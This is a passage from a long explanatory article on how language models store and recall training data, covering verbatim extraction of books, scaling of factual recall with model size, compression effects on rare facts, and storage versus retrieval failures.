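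The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, gained only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repetition late in training made them hallucinate more. Miao and Kearns think that where the method works, the model shifts its output towards facts it has learned with confidence. That makes free writing more accurate without teaching the model anything new. They warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

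### Missing data or missing memory?

Kalai and Vempala's bound is about coverage errors, which remain even with unlimited memory. The theorems on lossy storage and Guo and Li's theorem on membership testing are about errors that remain even if the training data contains every fact. An experimenter who controls both the data and the size of the model can tell the two causes apart:

| Test | If the data lacked the fact | If the memory lacked room |
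|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the model and keep the data | Errors stay | Errors fall |
| Add unrelated facts and keep the model | Errors stay | Errors may rise |
| Add documents that state the fact | Errors fall | Errors may remain |
| Ask for a second guess after a wrong answer | No better than chance | Sometimes better than chance |

Here "chance" means the best guess from the question and the general frequencies of answers. In the last test, a good second guess shows that the weights hold some information about the fact, but a bad one doesn't show that the fact was missing from the data, because a lossy code can favour one answer and treat all the others alike.

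Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek experiment comes close to the second test, because teaching the model more facts raised its error only on the facts it had been taught.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data can't by itself separate the causes of false answers. When that share rises, more facts are missing from the data, but the model also has less practice on the facts it did see. Miao and Kearns changed both at the same time. A direct check is to ask the model about the facts that appeared exactly once. Errors on those can't come from missing data, but they can come from too little training, failed retrieval or a full memory.

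Missing data seems a poor explanation for made-up references. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other works, so few should be missing from a large training set. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may represent titles less reliably than a database would. They also attribute mistakes in counting letters to poor representation, because models process text as tokens rather than letters.

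### A model that may abstain escapes the bound

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination isn't inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, explains that a model can avoid it by abstaining when uncertain.

In the example with 1,000 people, suppose the model states the 800 birthdays it has learned and says "I don't know" about the other 200. It makes no errors, which is possible because it no longer writes like its training data. All of its output is above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source text, so δ is 20% and the bound falls below zero.

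This doesn't make its confidence less reliable. The model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it abstains where the source would have given a date. Calibration ordinarily means that confidence matches the frequency of being right, and the model can be perfectly calibrated in that sense, because it is certain of 800 answers and all 800 are correct. Honest knowledge requires only this ordinary kind of calibration.

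A model can easily avoid errors if it doesn't have to be useful. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many questions a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach abstention because most benchmarks reward guessing, and propose a different way of scoring.

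Even with better scoring, the model would have to distinguish the 200 people whose birthdays it lacks from the people it has learned about. More memory can help it do this, though it can't supply birthdays that were never in the data.

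## What does text extracted from models show about what is stored exactly?

Long passages give clearer evidence of exact storage than single facts do, because a lucky guess can produce a correct birthday but hardly ever 38 consecutive words of a novel. Researchers look for exact storage through *extraction*, which means getting a model to output passages of its training text exactly or almost exactly. The usual test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and compares its continuation with the other 50, or about 38 words.

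The model gives each of those 50 tokens a probability based on everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the *extraction probability* p, the chance that a sampled continuation matches the text exactly. It also determines a code length, because someone with the weights and the prompt needs only −log₂ p more bits to encode the passage.

If p is one half, the passage takes one further bit to encode. At 2.9 bits per token, the figure used earlier to convert a training loss, 50 tokens of fresh text would take about 145 bits, so the other 144 must come from the weights. Even a small p can be evidence of storage. A model that gives each token of the passage a probability of 90% produces the whole passage only 0.5% of the time, but the passage still takes just 7.6 bits to encode.

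Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that people could extract training text, including phone numbers and email addresses, from a language model. In 2023 they reported that extraction increases with model size, prompt length, and the number of times the text is repeated in the training data. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this history and adds a test on whole books. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a close copy of all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the book's first 500 tokens.

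### How predictable is text the model has never seen?

The figure of 145 bits is only an illustration. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many bits unseen text actually requires by running the same test on passages published after the model's training ended.

One study tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so predictable wording could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the later passages turned out to be text that was also in the training data.

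For books, they used Llama 3.1 70B to compare older titles with newer ones by the same authors. They first removed quotations from older works, such as the lines of Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. In each of the new books, the most predictable 50-token passage had a probability of at most 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. Encoding that passage with the model therefore takes at least 70 to 90 bits, and every other 50-token passage in the same book takes at least as many. A hundred bits or more is a reasonable guess for a typical passage of new text.

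The comparison also reveals cases where the information comes from the prompt. If you ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence, it will do so whether or not it has seen the sentence before. The same problem is less obvious in a 2024 method that counts a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. The method succeeds on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

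A likely reason is that tokens in an artificial prompt can carry more information than tokens in ordinary English. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token can carry up to 15 bits, about five times the number needed to encode a token of new English text. Ten such tokens could therefore carry enough information to specify a 50-token passage, so a fair estimate of what the weights store has to account for the bits in the prompt.

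### Some books survive almost whole

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated p at every position. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation above a chosen probability. The table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel:

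| Model | Book | p at least 1% (up to 6.6 bits) | p at least 10% (up to 3.3 bits) | p at least 50% (up to 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
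| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Most of the models reproduced little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*, and Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But it stored a few books almost completely, including *1984*. Models of similar size also differed. At the study's usual threshold of 0.1%, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

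Llama 3.1 70B could write out all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. The researchers used *beam search*, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. They also inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

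Lack of room can't explain why *Sandman Slim* is missing. *Harry Potter* has about 82,000 words, or 110,000 tokens, which would take about 320,000 bits to store at 2.9 bits per token. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 140 billion bits. A more likely reason is that *Sandman Slim* was repeated less often in the training data. Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how closely a Llama model reproduced it. Popular books have more copies and quotations online, although popularity is only a rough measure of how often a text appears in the training data.

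### Commercial chatbots usually drift away from the text

The same kind of storage exists in commercial systems. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four systems from 2025. Each had to continue a book from a short opening passage, with no further help from the original. The score is the share of the book's words that appeared in the right order in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words:

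| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| 1984 | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Frankenstein | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| The Hobbit | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A Game of Thrones | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
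| Beloved | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Claude produced nearly complete copies of two books still under US copyright, *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*. The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for *Harry Potter*, including 95.8% for Claude. Most other attempts recovered less than 10%. We can't use these results to rank the systems by how much they store, because each ran with different settings. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low scores are weak evidence of how much it stores.

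In most runs, the output followed the book for at least part of the first chapter and then diverged. After that point, the text often kept the characters, themes and plot. In a scene from *A Game of Thrones*, a tall, gaunt creature with "flesh pale as milk" comes out of the dark wood. GPT-4.1 wrote a tall, gaunt shadow with "armor pale as bone" and glowing blue eyes. One would expect this from lossy storage, which keeps the gist and leaves the model to fill in plausible details. However, Ahmed and colleagues looked at only a few such passages and did not measure how common they are.

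When a model's output departs from the text of a book, the rest of the book may still be stored in the weights. The model continues from its own output, so after it departs from the text, its prompt no longer leads to the next stored passage. Restarting GPT-4.1 at the beginning of each chapter recovered more text than a single run from the start of the book.

A model can store a book well and still find it hard to reproduce perfectly. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 99.9% at each of a book's 110,000 positions. Correcting its predictions to restore the whole book then takes about 160 bits, roughly what 55 tokens of new text would need. If the model samples each token from its probabilities, it gets a 50-token passage right 95% of the time, but it writes the whole book without an error only about once in 10⁴⁸ attempts. Always choosing the most probable token avoids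 this problem as long as that token is always the correct one.

### Are small changes a sign of reconstruction?

Exact matching misses passages that differ from the original by even a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by at most five token changes out of 50. There are far too many variants to check, so the method uses beam search to find the most likely ones. The total is a lower bound on the true probability because it leaves out the variants the search doesn't find.

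With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages failed the exact test at the 0.1% threshold but passed when slightly altered versions counted. The exact text had a probability of zero for 1,289 of these, while the combined probability of the altered versions reached 0.86 for one passage. In one case, the versions differed only by a space ("money— that" and "money—that"), and their total probability was 0.78.

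The test samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so p is zero if even one token of the exact text ranks below the top 40. In the model's full distribution, the text would still have some probability and a finite code length.

Differences in spacing and punctuation are weak evidence of reconstruction. The training data may contain several editions of *The Great Gatsby*, and a model can reproduce one exactly while a researcher checks the output against another.

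Where Salinger wrote in *The Catcher in the Rye* that old people can get "a big bang" out of buying a blanket, Grok 3 wrote "a big kick", which is a more common idiom. The sentence still reads naturally and means the same, so nothing in it shows that a word was changed, just as nothing showed that the Xerox scanner's digits were wrong.

We can also count the bits needed to correct such a passage. Replacing one token takes about 21 bits, enough to specify one of 50 positions and one of 32,000 tokens. So a passage with one wrong token is still mostly stored. Correcting five arbitrary tokens would take about 96 bits, two thirds of the illustrative figure for fresh text. "Nearly exact" can therefore describe a passage that is missing only a space or one that has lost much of its information. In practice, allowing five changes produced almost no false matches on Wikipedia text from after OLMo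 2's training.

For factual knowledge, the number of wrong tokens can be a misleading measure of distortion. A 50-token biography that gets only the birth year wrong would pass a test that allows five changes, even though the year may be all the reader wanted to know.

Larger models do not always give the exact wording a larger share of the probability. For the typical extractable passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text accounted for about 28% of the total probability in Llama 2 7B, and for less in the larger versions. For many of the passages that only the 70B model could produce, most of the probability was on altered versions. For Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2, the exact text's share rose slightly with model size but stayed very low.

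### Repeated text, patterns and rare text

A model can reproduce a passage exactly for several reasons, and not all of them require storing the passage. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sort such passages into three kinds:

- **Recitation** covers text with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- **Reconstruction** covers text that follows a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered list.
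- **Recollection** covers everything else, which is mostly text that the model has seen only a few times.

"Reconstruction" here means producing the exact text, which is narrower than its meaning in rate-distortion theory. To write "Chapter 8" after "Chapter 7" in a list, a model needs almost no stored information about that particular list. By the measure of memorized bits introduced earlier, it has therefore memorized almost nothing.

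The study used passages that the open Pythia models continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Recitation accounted for most of these passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of the memorized passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Reconstruction barely increased, probably because even the smallest model had learned the simple patterns. The largest models therefore have more capacity for rare text, or need fewer repetitions to learn it.

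The 11.34% may overstate how much of this text is rare. Recollection is whatever remains after removing the other two kinds, and the rules for identifying patterns cover only repetition and counting. Much of the recollected code follows other kinds of templates, and much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text that resembles common passages but has a different translation or section number. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model has memorized those small differences, which would take far fewer bits than storing each version in full.

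#### Completing passages that researchers had removed

Near-copies also help explain how a model can complete a passage after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also removed text that shared shorter stretches with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

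The remaining completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments, and predictable text such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment's design with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Copies of a licence that name different copyright holders are near-duplicates because nearly all their words are the same.

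Liu and colleagues also built datasets from altered pieces of a chosen text. A model fine-tuned on these pieces could complete the text even though none of the text's longer word sequences appeared in the data. Making the pieces required the full text, and the model got the information from them.

None of this conflicts with the data-processing inequality, because deleting one copy of a passage doesn't delete the information if other documents still contain it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates should count as seen text, so these completions don't undermine extraction as evidence of memorization. But the completions do show that we cannot tell from an extracted passage which document it came from. In the *Harry Potter* case, extraction is evidence that the words are in the weights, but they could have come from the book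 itself, many quotations from it, or both.

### Text that doesn't come out may still be there

Some of the text that Llama 3.1 70B cannot easily reproduce has left clear traces in its weights. Cooper and colleagues found that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that the model has at least a 95% chance of producing exactly within 100,000 attempts per passage. But 68.5% of the book lies in passages with a probability above 10⁻²¹, the highest probability of any passage in a matched book the model had not seen.

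In code lengths, the 12.3% consists of passages of up to about 15 bits. Another 56% of the book has code lengths between 15 and 70 bits. These passages are too unlikely to come out by chance, but their codes are shorter than that of the most predictable passage in the unseen book. Producing a passage at the 70-bit end would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The model seems to have stored this middle part of the book only partially, as rate-distortion theory would suggest when memory is limited.

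The cut-off depends on a single comparison book, so its exact position is uncertain. But even when the cut-off probability was raised 100,000-fold, 55.6% of the tested book remained above it. The test provides no evidence either way for the last 31.5%.

How much text can be extracted also depends heavily on the prompt. In their 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% from the same weights with 800-token prompts. A longer prompt can make text easier to predict in general, but with 800-token prompts, the only text from an unseen book that passed the threshold was its copyright notice and popular quotations.

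Training a model to follow instructions can also hide stored text. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost nothing from any of the nine books that Ma and colleagues first tested. Further experiments recovered *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from it with a similarity of about 90%, so most of the text was still stored.

Successful extraction also doesn't show that a model can answer questions about a passage. These tests prompt the model with the exact 38 words that come before the passage, which people rarely quote when they ask about a novel. A model could continue a page perfectly and still fail when someone asks in ordinary language what happens on it. A model may also be able to answer questions about a page it can't reproduce, as GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* suggests, because it kept the characters and setting without the wording.

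Extraction also gives unusually clear evidence because the passages are long. Cooper and colleagues found that, to keep false alarms rare on Wikipedia text, a 10-token continuation needed a probability of at least 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009. A date of birth is only a few tokens long, so even a high probability is much weaker evidence that the model has stored the date.

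## Can we predict which facts a model will get right?

Llama 3.1 70B could write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, probably because its training data repeated *Harry Potter* far more often. Compression theory predicts a similar divide between individual facts. A bit of memory reduces training loss more the more often it is used, so a bit that stores a grammar rule saves more than one that stores a birthday. A compressor short of memory should therefore store all of a fact that the training text mentions 100 times before storing any part of one mentioned 10 times.

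When facts are equally common, the training loss barely favors an exact code over a lossy one. But when their frequencies differ, the best code stores every fact above a certain frequency exactly and stores nothing about the rest. A larger memory lowers that cutoff.

### Facts also compete with language

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, add the competition from ordinary text. They compare training to packing a bag of limited size, where it pays to take whatever is worth most per unit of space. They assume that the loss on web text falls with memory M as C + A/M^α. One more bit of memory then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1), while a bit about a fact that comes up with frequency *f* lowers the loss by *f*. So a fact is worth storing only if, roughly,

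*f* > αA / M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from losses on web text. A model ten times larger should therefore store facts that are about 19 times rarer.

To test this, they mixed 10,000 invented biographies into web text, some far more often than others, and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This cutoff fell about 14-fold for each tenfold increase in model size, fairly close to the prediction. They also tested models on PopQA, a set of real questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. The popularity cutoff again generally fell as models grew, but at different rates in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

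If all the facts in a dataset are equally common, they should cross the cutoff together. Gu and colleagues trained models with 410 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 1.28 million people. The models recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but recalled 80% of them when the share was 40%. Models with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, also recalled almost nothing until the share passed about 30%.

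Neither limited capacity nor short training explains these failures. At about 47 bits each, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's profiles, 320,000 biographies need 15 million bits, and a model with 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model of that size was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

Discarding facts can therefore increase the number that a model learns. When Gu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero to 23.5%. Keeping half raised it to 37.5%, but with 62.5% kept, it was again almost zero. Each additional biography makes the others rarer, until none is worth storing. An ideal learner with memory reserved for facts would never do worse by seeing more of them.

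### Size and frequency in real references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recall facts from real training data. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in a public catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked more than 8,900 references against catalogues. Each reference got a quality score from 0 to 1, based on how well its details matched a real publication and whether it was relevant.

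For 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token, the best fit was an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19.

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula gives these scores:

| Model size | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
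| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as making the literature roughly 1,600 times larger. The size of the literature, S, has a weak effect partly because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

The cutoff also shows up in the citation counts of the papers that models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models often reused templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

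Size and topic together explain 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 models, and size alone explains 42%. Fits within single model families explain 74% to 94%, but each uses only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well. Some of the remaining variance comes from training, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 in quality. The study is correlational because nobody outside the companies that train the models can change how often a topic appears in the training data.

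Matthew Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, so his co-authors compared its results with human ratings, excluding his own. The two agreed 94.4% of the time, and the service never classified an invented reference as real.

### How stored facts interfere

Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, the directions must overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. When the model reads out one fact, it also picks up a little of every other fact whose direction overlaps with it.

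Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. More parameters provide more dimensions, which reduces the noise from this overlap. More repetition in the training data strengthens a fact's signal. In this account, a model recalls a fact when the signal exceeds the noise.

Interference would also explain partly correct answers. Many references pointed to a real paper but had the wrong year, journal or co-author. Partly correct references appeared at every model size. The share of references that passed every check was 72% for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, 63% for the one with 70 billion and 30% for the one with 8 billion.

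The sigmoid doesn't show that interference is the cause. Each topic contains facts of many frequencies, so even a sharp cutoff for individual facts would average out to a smooth curve. Smith and colleagues say that their account motivated the formula but that they didn't derive the formula from it. Interference is also compatible with limited memory, since overlapping directions are one way a network could run out of capacity.

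### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers other kinds of fact, with 1,400 questions on subjects such as places, institutions and researchers. It sorts the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing strength, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model can answer it and the second can't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

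Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy, with an R² of 0.91. The gains came mostly from the middle tiers. A tenfold increase added 30 points in the fourth tier but only 7 in the first, where most models were already accurate, and 2 in the seventh. A cutoff that moves down as models grow would produce this pattern.

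However, part of this result comes from how the questions were selected. The author, Bojie Li, assigned questions to tiers by whether stronger models succeeded where weaker ones failed, and dropped about 15% of questions because a stronger reference model missed them and a weaker one got them right. Such questions may be ambiguous, but dropping them also removes evidence against a link with model size.

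Estimating a model's undisclosed size from its accuracy is much less exact. The 90% prediction interval extends about 3.2-fold in each direction, so the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Even that range depends on the scoring. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) examined the first version of the study, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. According to the study, a tier's score could fall below zero if a model gave many wrong answers, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which favoured small models that guess a lot. Sturb and LawrenceC also found that 9.4% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't consider that figure reliable either. Li accepted the criticism and said the method could not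 yet reliably estimate closed models' sizes. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

Refusals also distort the scores, because they count as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On fifth-tier questions, the newer model declined 85% of the time and the older one 15%. The newer model may have stored just as many facts, so its score is only a lower bound on what it has stored.

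#### Do newer models store more facts per parameter?

Li also tested whether models of a given size have improved over time. Earlier research had found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months. If that applied to these questions, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, which is not significantly different from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test that depends more on reasoning, accuracy at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

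This finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran on the first version. It fits the idea that better training can make reasoning more compact but can't shorten a list of unrelated facts. Still, the data don't rule out slow progress. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, and a year of progress at that rate would equal the gain from making the model about 1.8 times larger.

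### What happens when engineers remove bits from a finished model?

Engineers often shrink a trained model so that it needs less memory and computation to run. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits, and *pruning* sets some weights to zero. Neither repeats the training that selected which facts to keep, so the cutoff theory doesn't directly apply. Under the interference account, though, both methods add noise, so the facts with the weakest signals should disappear first.

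Early results suggested that compression easily damages factual recall in general. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning more than 30% of the weights hurt recall, while the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt survived pruning of 60% to 70%. But Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested 293 quantization settings in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) and found that reasoning was more sensitive than recall to the number of bits per weight. With 2-bit weights, models with at least 4 billion parameters failed at reasoning under every setting, but carefully chosen settings could restore much of their recall.

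Comparisons like these depend heavily on how researchers ask and score the questions. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, recomputed 13 published rankings of which abilities fail first. Nine of them shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for lucky guessing and answer format.

#### Do rare facts go first?

Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways, including two pruning methods and one quantization method. They looked only at questions the intact model answered correctly, and counted how often each answer appeared in a public training corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. Facts with rarer answers disappeared earlier in every model. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, where 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt contained the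 answer, the correlation was only 0.08, so the effect seems to come from recall.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 11 compression methods. On PopQA, compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones, although they were still more accurate on the famous ones.

Wang and Bagci attribute the disagreement to how rarity was measured. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, such as the country in a question about its capital. In Wang and Bagci's data, the frequency of the capital's name predicted whether a fact survived, even among equally common countries, but the frequency of the country's name had no consistent effect of its own.

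They also object that Wu and colleagues did not limit the comparison to facts the original model knew. But Wu and colleagues also counted how many originally correct answers each model lost, and the objection doesn't apply to that count. After one mild form of pruning, models lost 19% of their correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about other subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. The loss may be smaller for obscure subjects because models can guess many of their few correct answers from the question, and such answers need little stored information.

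A third study supports Wang and Bagci with a different measure. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines the effect of rounding a model's activations instead of its weights, and rates each fact by how many of three other models know it. Facts that fewer models knew were lost far more often, even among facts the original model was equally confident about. On balance, rare facts seem to be lost first, if rarity refers to the answer or the fact and not to the fame of its subject.

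#### Does a damaged model abstain?

In Wang and Bagci's tests, damaged models mostly made up answers. The wrong answers were fluent, followed the requested format, and tended to be familiar ones. When a model replaced one capital with another, the wrong capital was the more common name in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A model with little information about a fact makes the same kind of error when it gives the most common answer instead. But these prompts asked for the answer alone, so the tests don't show whether a damaged model would decline to answer if given the option.

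Confidence was only a weak warning sign. It fell more slowly than accuracy, and none of the signals that Wang and Bagci tried could reliably detect the loss without a set of known answers. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of the correct PopQA answers into wrong ones. The models' median confidence in these new errors was about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression, so many lost facts don't show up as confidence close to zero. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because a well-calibrated model is wrong about half the time when its confidence is 0.5.

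### Why single facts are harder to predict

Facts of the same kind can differ greatly from the average. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* includes questions about 345 computer scientists. On average, models recognized 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Yet citation counts and the h-index, another measure of academic impact, explained only about 35% of the differences in recognition between researchers. Many with more than 10,000 citations were recognized by fewer than a quarter of the models.

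Fame is a poor guide partly because some facts about a subject appear more often than others. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. For the most prominent subjects in the study, models answered 73% of the name questions and 47% of the year questions correctly. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and worse on those of towns.

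Wang and Bagci found that testing which facts survive random damage to a model helps predict which will survive pruning or quantization. The two correlated at 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for predictions from answer frequency alone. But the method needs questions with known answers, and it predicts which correct answers a model will lose, not whether a new answer is correct.

Knowing how often facts appear in training data can help a developer decide that questions about the founding dates of small towns need a search engine more than questions about capital cities do. But the developer can't tell from frequency alone whether a model has stored the date for a particular town, and the model may fail to recall even a date it has stored when asked.

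## Can a model hold a fact and still fail to retrieve it?

Compression theory traces wrong answers to information missing from the weights. A model may also answer wrongly because the question doesn't bring out information that the weights do hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) makes the strongest case for this explanation. It concludes that the leading models have stored nearly all the facts in its test, and that most of their remaining errors are failures of recall.

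### Separate tests for storage and recall

Each fact in the study links two things mentioned in a Wikipedia article. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test *encoding*, meaning whether the weights hold the fact, Calderon and colleagues gave the model the article's opening text up to the word "bassist" and had it continue. That text includes the band's city, its founding year and the other members' names, but not Paterson's. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. The model made eight attempts at each version, and it passed if most of its gradable answers to either one were right.

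To test *recall*, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist in different words. The other two went backwards and asked which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed on all four. The study covered 2,150 facts and 13 models, and it ran the recall test with and without *thinking*, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts:

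| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

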